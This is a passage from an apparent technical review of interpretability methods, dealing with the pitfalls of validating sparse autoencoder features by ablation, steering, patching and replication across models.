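The most relevant test for removal is ablating one feature at a time. Among ablations that changed the output, the gradient predicted the direction of the change in 91% to 97% of cases and the probe in 17% to 35%. The probe scored well below the 50% expected from guessing, partly because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of zero as wrong. Their probe uses only the last token, so it predicts zero whenever the feature is inactive there, even if the ablation changes earlier tokens.

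A probe that averages over tokens avoids most of these zeros. The probe missed the edit entirely for 9% to 53% of features when it used only the last token, and for at most 2% when it averaged. But the averaged probes still had the opposite sign to the attribution for 16% to 54% of features and overstated the size of the effect, so the choice of token explains only part of the failure.

Gradients predicted the direction of effects better than their size. The correlation between predicted and actual effects within a task averaged 0.94 in GPT-2 and 0.97 in Llama, but only about 0.6 in the two Gemma models.

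For one prompt, FDFI's ranking of features did not match the effects of ablating them. Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" 0.349 of the time. Ablating the top-ranked of the 39 features that FDFI selected for this task raises that probability only to 0.353. Ablating the 23rd-ranked feature raises it to 0.403, although the edit is only a quarter as large. The gradient predicted both changes closely. Guo and colleagues chose this example afterwards, using a rule that required attribution to have outperformed FDFI on the task, so it illustrates the problem but does not show how common it is.

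Guo and colleagues provide better evidence by comparing selection methods on new prompts. They used each method to select up to ten features per task, then ablated each set. Ablating the sets chosen by attribution had larger effects than ablating those chosen by correlation, a rank test or probe slope in all 28 combinations of model and task. The effects were also larger than those for sets chosen by FDFI in 23 of the 28 combinations, but the confidence interval for the average difference included zero. A careful observational method can therefore come close to attribution, at least for finding a set of features that matters.

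### Features that a probe uses and features that the model uses

*Decodability is Not Causality* applies a similar test to a probe for truth. Gemma-2-9B-Instruct received factual statements with an instruction to answer deceptively, and the test measured how often an ablation flipped its answer between "True" and "False". The probe separated true from false statements almost perfectly.

The experimenters ranked 16,384 SAE features by how closely each feature's direction aligns with the probe, and again by how steeply the model's preference for "True" over "False" changes with the feature's code. The two rankings shared only two features in their top 16 and 22 in their top 200. Each feature set in the table contains 16 features.

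| What the ablation removes | Answers flipped |
|---|---|
| The whole probe direction | 18.1% |
| Features with large contributions to the probe's score | 17.6% |
| Features high in both rankings | 12.1% |
| Features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% |
| Features with the steepest gradients | 5.4% |
| Random features | 0.8% |

Ablating the features most aligned with the probe flipped half as many answers as ablating those high in both rankings, even though it removed more than twice as much of the state (13.9% of its length, compared with 5.7%). Ablating a larger set of 54 features high in both rankings raised the share of flipped answers to 27%. Nearly all the flips went from "True" to "False", whatever the right answer was, so ablation did not make the model more honest.

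The steep-gradient ranking averages the absolute gradient and leaves out the size of the edit. It is therefore not an attribution, and its poor result need not contradict Guo and colleagues. Ablating a feature whose code is zero has no effect, however steep its gradient. Dropping the sign also allows features with opposite effects into the same set, where they can cancel.

The 17.6% is evidence against rejecting recordings altogether. A learned mask chose these features by multiplying each feature's alignment with the probe by its actual code, without using gradients. This probably worked because the probe's direction affects the model, as the 18.1% shows. For a probe whose direction has no effect, the same procedure would find features that contribute only to the probe's score. *Decodability is Not Causality* covers one model and one layer, so it does not show how often a probe's direction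 has an effect.

A probe's high accuracy also does not predict where an edit will work. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) found that a probe was perfectly accurate at all 32 layers of the multimodal model Chameleon-7B, but editing a single layer had the largest effect at layer 5.

### Geometric matches in a toy model

Another common argument for a feature is that its direction closely matches a known one. Nobody knows the true directions in a real network, so *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) uses a small artificial network that compresses 32 known features into 8 coordinates. The network represents 22 of them well and drops the rest. Bal trained SAEs on the network's states and counted a true feature as recovered if some SAE direction had an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with it. Bal then presented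 each true feature alone and checked whether the matching SAE feature became active, because ablating an inactive feature has no effect.

| | Well-trained SAE | Degraded SAE |
|---|---|---|
| True features recovered | 22 of 22 | 18 of 22 |
| Recovered, but the SAE feature is never active | 2 (9%) | 3 (17%) |

These figures come from a repeat of the experiment with fixed random seeds. The paper's abstract gives a much higher 77% for the degraded SAE, based on the first run, where 17 of all 22 pairs were inactive matches. Only one of the 17 had passed the 0.90 threshold, so 77% is not a failure rate for recovered features.

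In the well-trained SAE, both inactive matches had a cosine above 0.999. This happens because the toy network stores some pairs of features along the same line in opposite directions, w_i ≈ −w_j. The SAE learns one direction for the line, and because codes cannot be negative, its feature is active for only one member of the pair. The other member still has a near-perfect cosine when the sign is ignored.

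Ablating the SAE feature has no effect on this other member, but steering works. When Bal pushed the state the opposite way along the same direction, the output for the missing feature rose. In one case, it rose 310 times as much as the other outputs moved on average. Steering along a direction can therefore work even if its SAE feature plays no part when the concept is present.

This flaw comes partly from ignoring the sign of the cosine. Every inactive match in the main repeat run belonged to such a pair, so keeping the sign would have excluded them all. Among features that did become active, the cosine predicted the specificity of ablation's effect fairly well in the well-trained SAE (correlation 0.86 with the logarithm of specificity) and less well in the degraded SAE (0.47). A geometric match is therefore some evidence that ablation will have a specific effect, but it is incomplete,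 and it is less reliable when the SAE is poor.

Bal also tried the method on a published SAE for GPT-2 small, with 83 concepts he defined by sets of prompts. Only seven matches passed a lower threshold of 0.5, and one of them was never active, so there were too few to estimate a rate. *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (2024) had earlier found a wider gap in small networks trained on artificial grammars, where interpretable features were easy to find but rarely affected the output.

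### What correlation is good for

Correlation often narrows the search for features to ablate, which matters since nobody can ablate millions of features one by one on every prompt. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) selected features by their activity while language models learned tasks from examples in the prompt. Across 12 combinations of task and SAE type, ablating the selected sets lowered accuracy by 4.3 to 82.1 percentage points, and in every case by more than ablating equally active random features did.

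In *CorrSteer*, Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2025) pick the feature in each layer that correlates best with correct answers, amplify it, and keep it only if the model's results improve. In Llama-3.1-8B, they kept 27 of 31 candidates for refusing harmful requests, 24 for a general knowledge test, and only 5 for a harder version of that test. Correlation produced useful candidates for each task, but only amplifying them showed how many worked. Because these tests amplified features, they do not establish what removing them would do.

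Testing a useless candidate wastes one experiment, but a shortlist can also leave out features that affect the behaviour, and testing the list won't reveal them. These omissions are a serious problem for someone who claims to have found the features behind a behaviour, though they matter little to someone who just wants a few features that steer a model. The list may also favour features that track superficial cues. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* argues that features chosen because they are more active on reasoning than on other text may track cues that accompany reasoning rather than the reasoning itself.

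With access to the weights, there is less need to search by correlation, because attribution can screen the whole dictionary with one backward pass per prompt. Even among features that FDFI had already selected, attribution was better than FDFI's own score at finding the strongest. In 16 of 28 combinations of model and task, attribution gave the top rank to the feature with the largest response to steering by its maximum activation. FDFI's score did so in 3, about as many as expected by chance.

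Recorded activations are still essential for working out what a feature responds to, which no gradient of the output can show. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) distinguishes input features, which capture patterns in the text a model receives, from output features, which directly change the words it produces. Features with a high input score and a low output score had little effect when used for steering. *From Input to Output* (2026) combined both kinds of evidence to choose features for steering in Gemma-2-2B, which worked better than filtering by output score alone.

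## When one learned direction carries several correlated features

Correlation can mislead a researcher choosing a feature to remove, and it can also distort the features an SAE learns. If two concepts nearly always occur together in the network states used to train the SAE, it may represent both with a single direction. Ablating that direction then removes both concepts, even if the feature's label mentions only one.

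### Beaks and feathers

Suppose an image model represents beaks by a unit vector f₁ and feathers by a perpendicular unit vector f₂. The state is Bf₁ + Ff₂, where B is 1 if the image shows a beak, F is 1 if it shows feathers, and each is otherwise 0. The later layers compute 2B, so feathers have no effect on the output. If every training image shows either a whole bird or no bird, an SAE can reconstruct all of them with one feature, whose direction is

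d = (f₁ + f₂)/√2

Even an SAE with room for two features would tend to learn this combined feature, because the sparsity penalty grows with the sum of the codes. On a bird, the combined feature has a code of 1.41, while two separate features would each have a code of 1, for a total of 2. A researcher who looks at the images that activate the combined feature could reasonably label it "feathers".

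The code is the projection of the state onto d, so ablation subtracts half of B + F from each coordinate.

| Image | State | Code | State after ablation | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | (1, 1) | 1.41 | (0, 0) | −2 |
| Feathers without a beak | (0, 1) | 0.71 | (−0.5, 0.5) | −1 |
| Beak without feathers | (1, 0) | 0.71 | (0.5, −0.5) | −1 |
| Neither | (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |

Natural changes in feathers do not affect the model's output, but ablation can suggest that the model relies on them. On a bird, ablation lowers the output by 2. On an image with feathers but no beak, such as a feather boa, it still lowers the output by 1, because it pushes the beak coordinate down to −0.5. A balanced test set does not help either. If all four combinations of feathers and beak are equally common, ablation lowers the output by an average of 1 more on images with feathers than on images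 without them, as it might if the model used feathers.

Images with only a beak or only feathers show that the label is wrong, because the feature is equally active on both. But a researcher would see this in the codes, not in the effects of ablation. The result for the boa also depends on how the later layers treat negative values. If they computed max(0, 2B), ablation would have no effect on the boa, and the check would work.

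### Hedging

In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) use the term "hedging" for the mixing of correlated concepts in one learned direction, and trace it to the reconstruction part of the loss. It arises when a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has too few features to give each concept its own.

A simple case shows why. Suppose an SAE has only one feature, whose code is 1 when concept 1 is present and 0 when it is absent. To minimise the squared error, the reconstruction must equal the average state in each of the two cases. The offset b is then the average state without concept 1, and the feature's direction is the difference between the two averages:

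b = P(2 | not 1) f₂

d = f₁ + [P(2 | 1) − P(2 | not 1)] f₂

Here P(2 | 1) is the probability that concept 2 is present when concept 1 is. Unless the two concepts are independent, the best direction for concept 1 includes some of concept 2.

Chanin and colleagues trained single-feature SAEs on artificial states made from two perpendicular directions in 50 dimensions. Concept 1 was present in a quarter of the states.

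| Relation between the concepts | P(2 \| 1) | P(2 \| not 1) | What the feature learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | f₁ alone, while b learned 0.2f₂ |
| Concept 2 occurs only with concept 1 | 0.2 | 0 | f₁ and about a quarter as much f₂ |
| Positive correlation | 0.2 | 0.1 | f₁ and some f₂ with a weak sparsity penalty, f₁ alone with a strong one |
| Negative correlation | 0.1 | 0.2 | f₁ minus some f₂ |

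The formula gives the right sign in every row and the exact offset in the first row. In the second row, it predicts a ratio of 0.2 instead of 0.25 because it assumes that the encoder responds only to concept 1. If the encoder row equals the decoder direction and there is no offset, the best ratio is 0.24.

A stronger sparsity penalty prevented hedging only when the correlation was positive. In that case, including f₂ makes the feature active on more states, those that contain only concept 2, which increases the penalty. The penalty doesn't help when concept 2 never occurs alone, because no such states exist, or when the correlation is negative, because the f₂ component then makes the feature less active. Adding a second feature worked better, because the SAE then learned both directions correctly whether the correlation was positive or negative.

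Nobody knows how many features an SAE for a real language model would need. To look for hedging in such SAEs, Chanin and colleagues added 64 new features to a trained SAE and continued training. An old feature that had carried part of a new feature's direction should then lose that part. For comparison, they trained a copy for equally long without adding features, and they subtracted the overlap expected from random directions. In Gemma-2-2B, hedging fell sharply as they increased the dictionary from 128 to 65,536 features, but it never reached zero. In one case, they added a single feature, which learned to respond to style sheets in web pages. The old feature that lost most to it responded to "rel", an attribute that web pages mainly use to link style sheets.

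### Absorption and splitting

A larger dictionary reduces hedging but worsens a problem that Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) call absorption. In *A is for Absorption*, they found that a general feature, such as "starts with S", can be inactive on particular words that start with S. The direction of a more specific feature, such as one for the word "short", then includes the general concept.

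Absorption comes from the sparsity penalty. Let f₁ stand for "starts with S" and f₂ for "short", and let δ, between 0 and 1, be the degree of absorption. The encoder rows and decoder directions of the two features are

w₁ = f₁ − δf₂, d₁ = f₁

w₂ = f₂, d₂ = f₂ + δf₁

The state on "short" is f₁ + f₂, and the codes are 1 − δ and 1. The reconstruction is (1 − δ)f₁ + (f₂ + δf₁), which equals the state for every δ. But the sum of the codes is 2 − δ, so the loss is lowest at δ = 1, where the general feature is inactive on "short". The sum falls partly because d₂ gets longer, but if all directions must have unit length, it still falls from 2 to 1.41.

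In an SAE for layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues found a feature that identified tokens starting with S fairly well, with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.81, but was inactive on "short". When they asked the model for the first letter of that word, ablating a feature that responds to variants of "short" had by far the largest effect. This feature's direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with a probe for the letter S, about a fifth of the general feature's cosine, but it was active about five times as strongly. It therefore contributed about as much of the probe's direction as the general feature does when active.

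Ablation would be misleading for both the "starts with S" feature and the "short" feature. Removing "starts with S" has no effect on the word "short", although the model does use the word's first letter. Removing "short" has a large effect on spelling, because it also removes the information about the first letter. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and found more of it in larger and sparser dictionaries. They probably undercounted, because they only counted cases where the general feature was completely inactive and a single other feature dominated. In their artificial data, the general feature often stayed weakly active.

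In a related effect called splitting, a larger SAE replaces one general feature with several specific ones. One SAE for Gemma-2-2B had separate features for tokens starting with a capital L and tokens starting with a small l. The sparsity penalty can favour splitting too. If a capital L is the sum of one direction for the letter and another for capitals, two general features need codes of 1 each, for a total of 2, while one specific feature needs a single code of 1.41. Chanin and colleagues consider splitting less harmful than absorption because the specific features are still easy to recognise. But ablating only one of them leaves the concept intact on inputs that activate the others. The same may happen when a concept has different directions in images and text.

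One test for splitting is to train a probe on the best k features for a concept, then add one more feature. The concept counts as split if this raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. *Tree SAE* (2026) still uses this test and threshold.

No dictionary size avoids all of these problems. Matryoshka SAEs require small groups of features to reconstruct the state on their own. This reduces absorption but increases hedging, because each small group is in effect a small dictionary. *Feature Hedging* proposes giving the small groups less weight in the loss so that the two errors cancel. This worked almost perfectly in artificial data with one general concept and three equally common specific ones. When the specific concepts had different frequencies, no single weight worked for all of them.

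### Separating the concepts in the edit

If better training cannot guarantee that a direction carries only one concept, the experiment has to separate the concepts. In the bird example, several edits to the network's state for a whole bird produce different results.

| Edit | Edited state | Change in output |
|---|---|---|
| Set the feature's code to zero | (0, 0) | −2 |
| Set the code to its value on a bird without feathers | (0.5, 0.5) | −1 |
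| Insert the whole state of a bird without feathers | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Insert the whole state of a bird without a beak | (0, 1) | −2 |
| Subtract only the part of the feature perpendicular to f₁ | (1, 0) | 0 |

Whole-state patching gives the right answer for both concepts because it does not use the learned direction d. Setting the code to its counterfactual value is not enough, since this still moves the state along d. The difference between −1 and 0 shows that the feature's effect on the output is not an effect of feathers. But whole-state patching requires a matched image in which only the feathers are missing. It also tests the concept rather than the feature, so it doesn't show what the feature represents.

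The last row is a conditional ablation, which removes the feature while holding the beak coordinate fixed. Chanin and colleagues did this with the "short" feature in Gemma. After they removed the probe's direction from the feature, ablating it no longer had a significant effect on the first letter. This is good evidence that the absorbed letter caused the original effect.

Conditional ablation needs a separate estimate of f₁, but a probe trained on images where beaks and feathers always occur together would learn a mixture too. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured how well several methods identify concepts as the correlation between them increases. They generated about 380,000 sentences with known sentiment, topic, tense and voice, and controlled how often positive sentiment occurred in sentences about science. Probes identified the concepts about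 equally well up to a correlation of 0.5 and then got worse. A type of SAE trained on the differences between pairs of sentences stayed consistent even at a correlation of 1. In principle, a few sentences that contain one concept without the other are enough to separate the two.

Joint ablation, which removes several features at once, helps most when one concept is split across several features. For example, removing the features for capital and small L together tests whether the model depends on the letter at all. Joint ablation is less useful when one direction mixes several features, because it shows only that something in the removed set matters. Checking whether the effects of two features add up doesn't help either, because they always do if the output is linear, however mixed the directions are.

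Mueller and colleagues found this pattern in Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. Most SAE features predicted only one of the four concepts, although each concept was spread over about ten features. They then steered the best feature for each concept to five times its highest recorded activation and used probes on the last layer to measure the change in every concept. For each combination of model, SAE type and correlation, the ratio of the intended change to the sum of the changes in the other concepts averaged between 0.25 and 0.84, so the side effects together were larger than the intended effect. Yet the effect of steering two features at once was almost exactly the sum of their separate effects (R² of at least 0.98).

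Steering a feature that responds to one concept can change several. Correlations in the SAE's training data don't fully explain these side effects, since raising the correlation between sentiment and topic from 0.1 to 0.9 left the pattern much the same. The later layers may link the concepts, or the strong steering may have pushed the network's internal states too far from natural ones.

### Scoring the side effects

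The natural next step is to measure side effects as a standard part of the test. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, built a benchmark for this from entities with several known attributes. For example, a researcher claims that a feature represents a city's continent. Activation patching gives the feature its value from a sentence about Tokyo while the model processes a sentence about Paris. The model should now place Paris in Asia, but it should still answer that people there speak French. The score is

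Disentangle = ½ (Cause + Iso)

Cause is the share of prompts about the target attribute for which the answer changes from Paris's to Tokyo's. Iso, short for isolation, is the share of prompts about other attributes for which the answer is still Paris's. An edit with no effect has a Cause of 0 and an Iso of 1. Replacing everything the model represents about the city would give a Cause of about 1 and an Iso of about 0, so the average of Cause and Iso is about one half for either edit.

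*SAEBench* (2025) applies this test to SAEs, using a learned mask to choose which features to transfer. *MIB* (Mueller et al.) compares SAE features with other units. Half of its test prompts are about the attribute that the edit should change, and half are about another attribute. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for Gemma-2-2B at each method's best layer.

| What the patch transfers | Continent | Country | Language |
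|---|---|---|---|
| Directions learned by DAS | 85 | 67 | 70 |
| Selected SAE features | 72 | 56 | 59 |
| Selected coordinates of the state | 71 | 65 | 58 |
| The whole state | 62 | 57 | 56 |

SAE features did no better overall than plain coordinates on this test, and in Llama-3.1-8B they did worse on all three attributes. DAS did best, which is unsurprising because it learns its directions from the same outputs that are used for scoring. A direction that works through a dormant pathway could still get a perfect score.

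A low isolation score, which means that editing one attribute also changed others, is hard to interpret. If a model works out the continent from the country, a perfect edit of the country would change both answers and lower the score. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that two attributes may be inseparable in a particular model, and they consider evidence of this informative about how the model organises its knowledge. A high score applies only to the attributes tested. If the "feathers" feature also carries information about beaks, a test limited to colour and size would miss this, but a question that depends on the beak would reveal it.

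SAEBench also includes an ablation test called targeted probe perturbation. It trains a probe for each of several classes, ablates the features linked to one class, and checks whether only that class's probe gets worse. A related test, spurious concept removal, ablates features to remove an unwanted concept from a biased probe. Both should measure how well an SAE separates concepts, but in *Feature Hedging* their scores were best at different weights for the matryoshka groups, and Chanin and colleagues could not fully explain why. Both tests score probes, so a good result does not show that the model's own output changes selectively.

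### Repeating the ablation with another SAE

A different check is to repeat the ablation with another SAE trained on the same layer, as in the comparison of random seeds that Li published in November 2026. If δ is the change that one feature's ablation makes to all the vectors an image encoder returns, and δ′ is the change from ablating its match in the second SAE, the output error is

ε = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²

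with both sums taken over the test images. A pair passes if ε is at most 0.25, the square of one half.

In each of three settings, Li sampled 128 features from each of five SAEs and matched every feature with one from each of the other four. For one control, Li froze the decoder directions of some SAEs at random values and trained only their other parameters. For another, Li kept the trained SAEs but shuffled the matches.

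| Encoder and layer | Features active per token | Matched pairs that pass | Random directions | Shuffled matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 552 | 304 of 2,560 (12%) | 0 of 3,200 | 0 of 1,536 |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 223 | 1,057 of 2,560 (41%) | 0 of 3,200 | 0 of 1,536 |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 76 | 1,790 of 2,560 (70%) | 0 of 3,200 | 0 of 1,536 |

The zeros show that the passes don't come from a lenient test. Changing the bound changes the percentages but not the overall pattern. In the first setting, 7.5% of pairs pass with a bound of 0.1 and 16.3% with a bound of 0.5. The settings differ in several ways, so the table doesn't show whether the layer, the dictionary size or the number of active features causes the differences in their percentages.

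Similar directions are not enough for a pass. In the first setting, 208 of the 512 pairs with both encoder and decoder cosines above 0.7 failed. The contributions that two features make at the edited layer differ by a relative squared error of

1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the cosine between their decoder directions, ρ is the cosine between their codes across all image tokens, and r is the ratio of the codes' overall sizes. With c = 0.95, ρ = 0.7 and r = 1, the error is 0.67, even though the directions are almost the same. Li found that this quantity predicted the result of the output test for all but about 1% of pairs. Li added this analysis after the main comparison, but it worked about as well on a second sample of features.

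The first measurement can still be correct when a replication fails, because ablating the original feature does change the output by δ. The network may also still use the concept, since the second SAE may divide the same information differently. But simple splitting does not seem to explain most failures. When Li replaced a feature with a weighted sum of all the second SAE's features, this rescued at most 11 of the hundreds of poorly matched pairs in each setting. Training on only 4,000 images may also have made the features less stable than those of larger SAEs.

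A failure does undermine a claim about "the network's feather feature". Only 50, 211 and 368 of the 640 sampled features in the three settings passed with their matches in all four other SAEs.

A feature's recurrence across training runs does not validate its meaning, as Lamsiyah and colleagues point out. Li tried to check whether matched features keep their names, but the object labels in the image collection were too coarse to name more than a tenth of the features. SAEs trained on the same states with the same loss can all learn the same mixture. In the bird example, the SAE from every seed could learn d, and the ablations would match perfectly even though the label "feathers" was wrong. It would be more informative to train the second SAE on images in which beaks and feathers vary separately.

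## Redundant features, missing effects and general damage

Ablating a feature may leave the output unchanged even though the network uses the feature, because another feature can do the same job. It may also change the output a great deal even though the feature has no particular role in the task, because the edit damages something the network uses for many tasks. Both problems can occur even if the feature represents a single concept and the replacement value is sensible.

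### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

Researchers usually describe ablation results in terms of necessity, sufficiency and specificity. These terms have a definite meaning only when the edit, task and inputs are specified.

- A feature is necessary for a task if performance falls when the edit removes it.
- A set of features is sufficient if performance survives when the edit removes everything outside the set.
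- A feature is specific to a task if removing it harms that task more than it harms other tasks, or more than removing other tasks' features does.

A feature can be necessary under zero ablation but not when an optimised constant replaces it. A feature for plural subjects can be necessary on sentences with plural subjects and irrelevant on all others.

Removing almost anything from a network does some harm, so necessity also needs a baseline. Li and Subramani compare a circuit with a random set of the same size and the same mix of component types:

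necessity = (accuracy without the control set − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the intact model

If a model scores 80% intact, 70% without the control set and 30% without the circuit, the circuit's necessity is 0.5.

The connections with the strongest individual effects may not be enough together to reproduce a network's answer. *FlyHack* (2026) tested this in ten versions of a 604-connection model of the fly's visual system. A set of connections passed if it gave roughly the full model's answer on at least six of eight clips of moving patterns, with all other connections set to zero. When the experimenters added connections in order of their individual effects, they needed a median of 320 to pass. When they instead held the other connections at their mean values for the same clip, a search found passing sets in 16 of 20 cases, with a median of 4.5 connections. But only three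 of those sets contained any path from the light-sensitive cells to the output, so the inserted means must have supplied information about the clip.

### When either feature is enough

Suppose a network's output is max(a, b), where a and b are features that both equal 1. Removing either feature leaves the output at 1 because the other is still there, but removing both lowers it to 0. A researcher who ablates one feature at a time would conclude that the network uses neither, although its output depends entirely on the pair.

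The table compares this case with two other ways of combining the features. The last column shows the result of removing both features and then restoring only a.

| Output | Intact value | Remove a | Remove b | Remove both | Restore a alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| max(a, b) | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| a + b | 2 | −1 | −1 | −2 | +1 |
| min(a, b) | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) calls these combinations OR, ADDER and AND gates. It proves that corrupting parts of an intact run cannot recover a complete OR gate, while restoring parts of a corrupted run cannot recover a complete AND gate. Using both methods can find all three types of gate.

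Philosophers call the max(a, b) case overdetermination. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, uses a standard example in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. The bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, so its breaking doesn't depend on either throw alone. Ablation also tests whether an effect depends on the part removed, so Mueller argues that ablating components one at a time will systematically miss redundant causes. Partly redundant causes can be missed too. For example, two neurons may each push a later unit almost to its maximum, so removing either one changes the unit's output very little.

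Mueller recommends ablating components in sets as well as singly. He also recommends injecting high activations where a component is inactive, in addition to removing it where it is active. Injection can reveal a feature that is enough to produce an effect by itself, though it can also act through a dormant pathway. In 2024, Mueller acknowledged that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination, where several active causes are each enough to produce the effect, in a large language model. He also acknowledged that the causes of an effect often add up, so that removing any one of them still changes it. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes how an algorithm that prunes connections one at a time can return different circuits for the same computation when routes are redundant, because it has to keep one route and small differences between inputs can decide which.

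Ablating two features together has a larger effect than the sum of their single effects if the network computes max(a, b), and a smaller effect if it computes min(a, b). *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) ablated SAE features in Geneformer, a model trained on gene activity in single cells. The joint effect was 0.74 times the sum for pairs of features from the same biological pathway and 0.59 times the sum for groups of three. The paper calls this redundancy, but redundancy of the max(a, b) kind would make the joint effect larger than the sum. A smaller joint effect would be expected if the network needs both features, if one feature acts through the other, or if the measure of the effect levels off. In all three cases, ablating a single feature would still reveal its effect.

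### When one feature keeps another from acting

In a related case, called preemption, one cause prevents another from having its effect. For example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's breaks it before Billy's arrives. Suppose a network's output is a + b, where b = 1 − a. In the intact run, a is 1 and b is 0. Removing a makes b rise to 1, so the output stays at 1. Removing b doesn't change the output either, because b is already 0.

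With preemption, as with max(a, b), removing either feature alone has no effect, and removing both lowers the output to 0. But in the unmodified run, both features are active in the max(a, b) network, while only a produces the output in the preemption network, with b as a backup. Researchers can therefore distinguish the two networks from their recorded activations, but not from these ablation results.

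*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) describes the computer scientist Joseph Halpern's remedy, which is to hold some other variables at their actual values while changing the suspected cause. If b stays at 0, removing a lowers the output to 0, so a caused the output. In a network, this means measuring a direct effect. This remedy does not help with max(a, b), where b is actually 1 and only removing both a and b lowers the output.

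If a backup fully compensates for the loss of the primary cause, ordinary ablation misses both. Mueller's suggestion that ablation would find the primary cause and miss only the backup therefore holds only when compensation is incomplete, as it usually is in the language models that researchers have examined.

### Self-repair in language models

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) provided the first systematic evidence of such compensation, though Kevin Wang and colleagues had already noticed backup heads in GPT-2 small. McGrath and colleagues studied a 7-billion-parameter language model on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport a named athlete played. For each layer, they measured how much its output directly raised the score (logit) of the model's preferred answer. They then replaced the layer's output with its output on 15 other prompts and measured how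 far the score fell.

If later layers only passed on the damage, the preferred answer's score should fall by at least the lost direct contribution. For most prompts and layers, it fell by less. Ablating an attention layer often made a later attention layer contribute more. Late MLPs, which normally lower the preferred answer's score, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these changes together restored about 70% of the loss, so ablation would make a layer that directly contributed 1.0 appear to contribute only about 0.3. The model was trained without dropout, the practice of randomly switching off units during training, so dropout cannot be the general explanation.

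Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same thing when they ablated single attention heads on ordinary text, in several families of models. The amount of repair varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes it exceeded the loss, so that removing a head improved the prediction. They attributed possibly 30% of the repair to a simple rescaling. Before producing its output, a transformer divides the final state by a factor S that grows with the state's length. Removing a head usually shortens the state, so S falls to S′ and everything left in the state counts for more:

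change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct contribution

Suppose the original score is 10, the head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head then changes the score by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31. Rescaling makes the drop more than a third smaller than the head's contribution, even though no other component reacts.

To find backups, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, ablate each component twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a known set of primary components. They rank components by how much the effect grows. In max(a, b), for example, the effect of removing b grows from 0 to 1 once a is gone. They also prove that a perfectly dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect as an irrelevant component, so no score based on these three measurements can tell them apart.

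One test of the method used the two-name task in GPT-2 small. Removing the three main heads that copy the right name changed the model's preference for that name, originally 2.57, by only 0.28. Removing those heads together with eight documented backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. The method's ranking separated the backups from other heads with an AUC of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best score computed from the intact model reached 0.67. The method only works if the researcher already knows the primary set, which in this test was the three main heads.

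Ahmad and colleagues dispute the idea that backups switch on when a component is removed. Suppose a component adds 1 to the output and a later neuron always subtracts 0.7 of whatever the component adds. Removing the component lowers the output by only 0.3, which looks like a repair of 0.7, although the neuron follows the same rule as before. The component's net contribution in the unmodified network is 0.3. If a backup had switched on instead, the component would normally contribute 1, and 0.3 would understate its effect.

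To separate the two explanations, they set important neurons to a series of values and measured the contribution E of later components at each one. A backup that switches on should stay flat and then rise, while a fixed rule should give a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here λ sets the replacement value, with 1 giving the original value and −1 the counterfactual one. The constants "own" and γ belong to the later component. On a true-or-false task in four language models, 68 of the 81 later components they tested had a slope γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those components opposed the neuron's signal. Lines fitted at three values of λ predicted the results at two intermediate values fairly well (R² from 0.65 to 0.91). Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the changes they checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate for ordinary text.

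In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test on the two-name task also followed the rule. Gong and colleagues' results are compatible with this because they compare only two states of the model, which can't distinguish a switch from a gradual response. The evidence for a fixed rule is good for this true-or-false task, but Ahmad and colleagues read only one answer token and chose components whose outputs promote or suppress words for truth and falsity. Other tasks may still have real backups. All four studies removed layers, heads or neurons, so they do not show how strongly networks compensate for losing one SAE feature.

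### Small effects in an aircraft classifier

Removing a feature can have a small effect for reasons other than compensation. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) trained an SAE on the last feature layer of an image classifier that recognised 70 aircraft families with 92.2% accuracy. Sharma chose eight features by hand, including ones for landing gear, cabin windows and biplane struts. For each feature, Sharma took the 50 image patches that activated it most and compared the effect of removing the feature with the effect of blurring the image.

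| Edit | Fall in the right class's score | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Feature removed at its most active position | 0.007 | 0% |
| Feature removed at all 49 positions | 0.098 | 0% |
| Patch blurred | 0.478 | 1.5% |
| Patch and its neighbours blurred | 4.503 | 22% |
| Random patch and its neighbours blurred | 1.074 | 4.5% |

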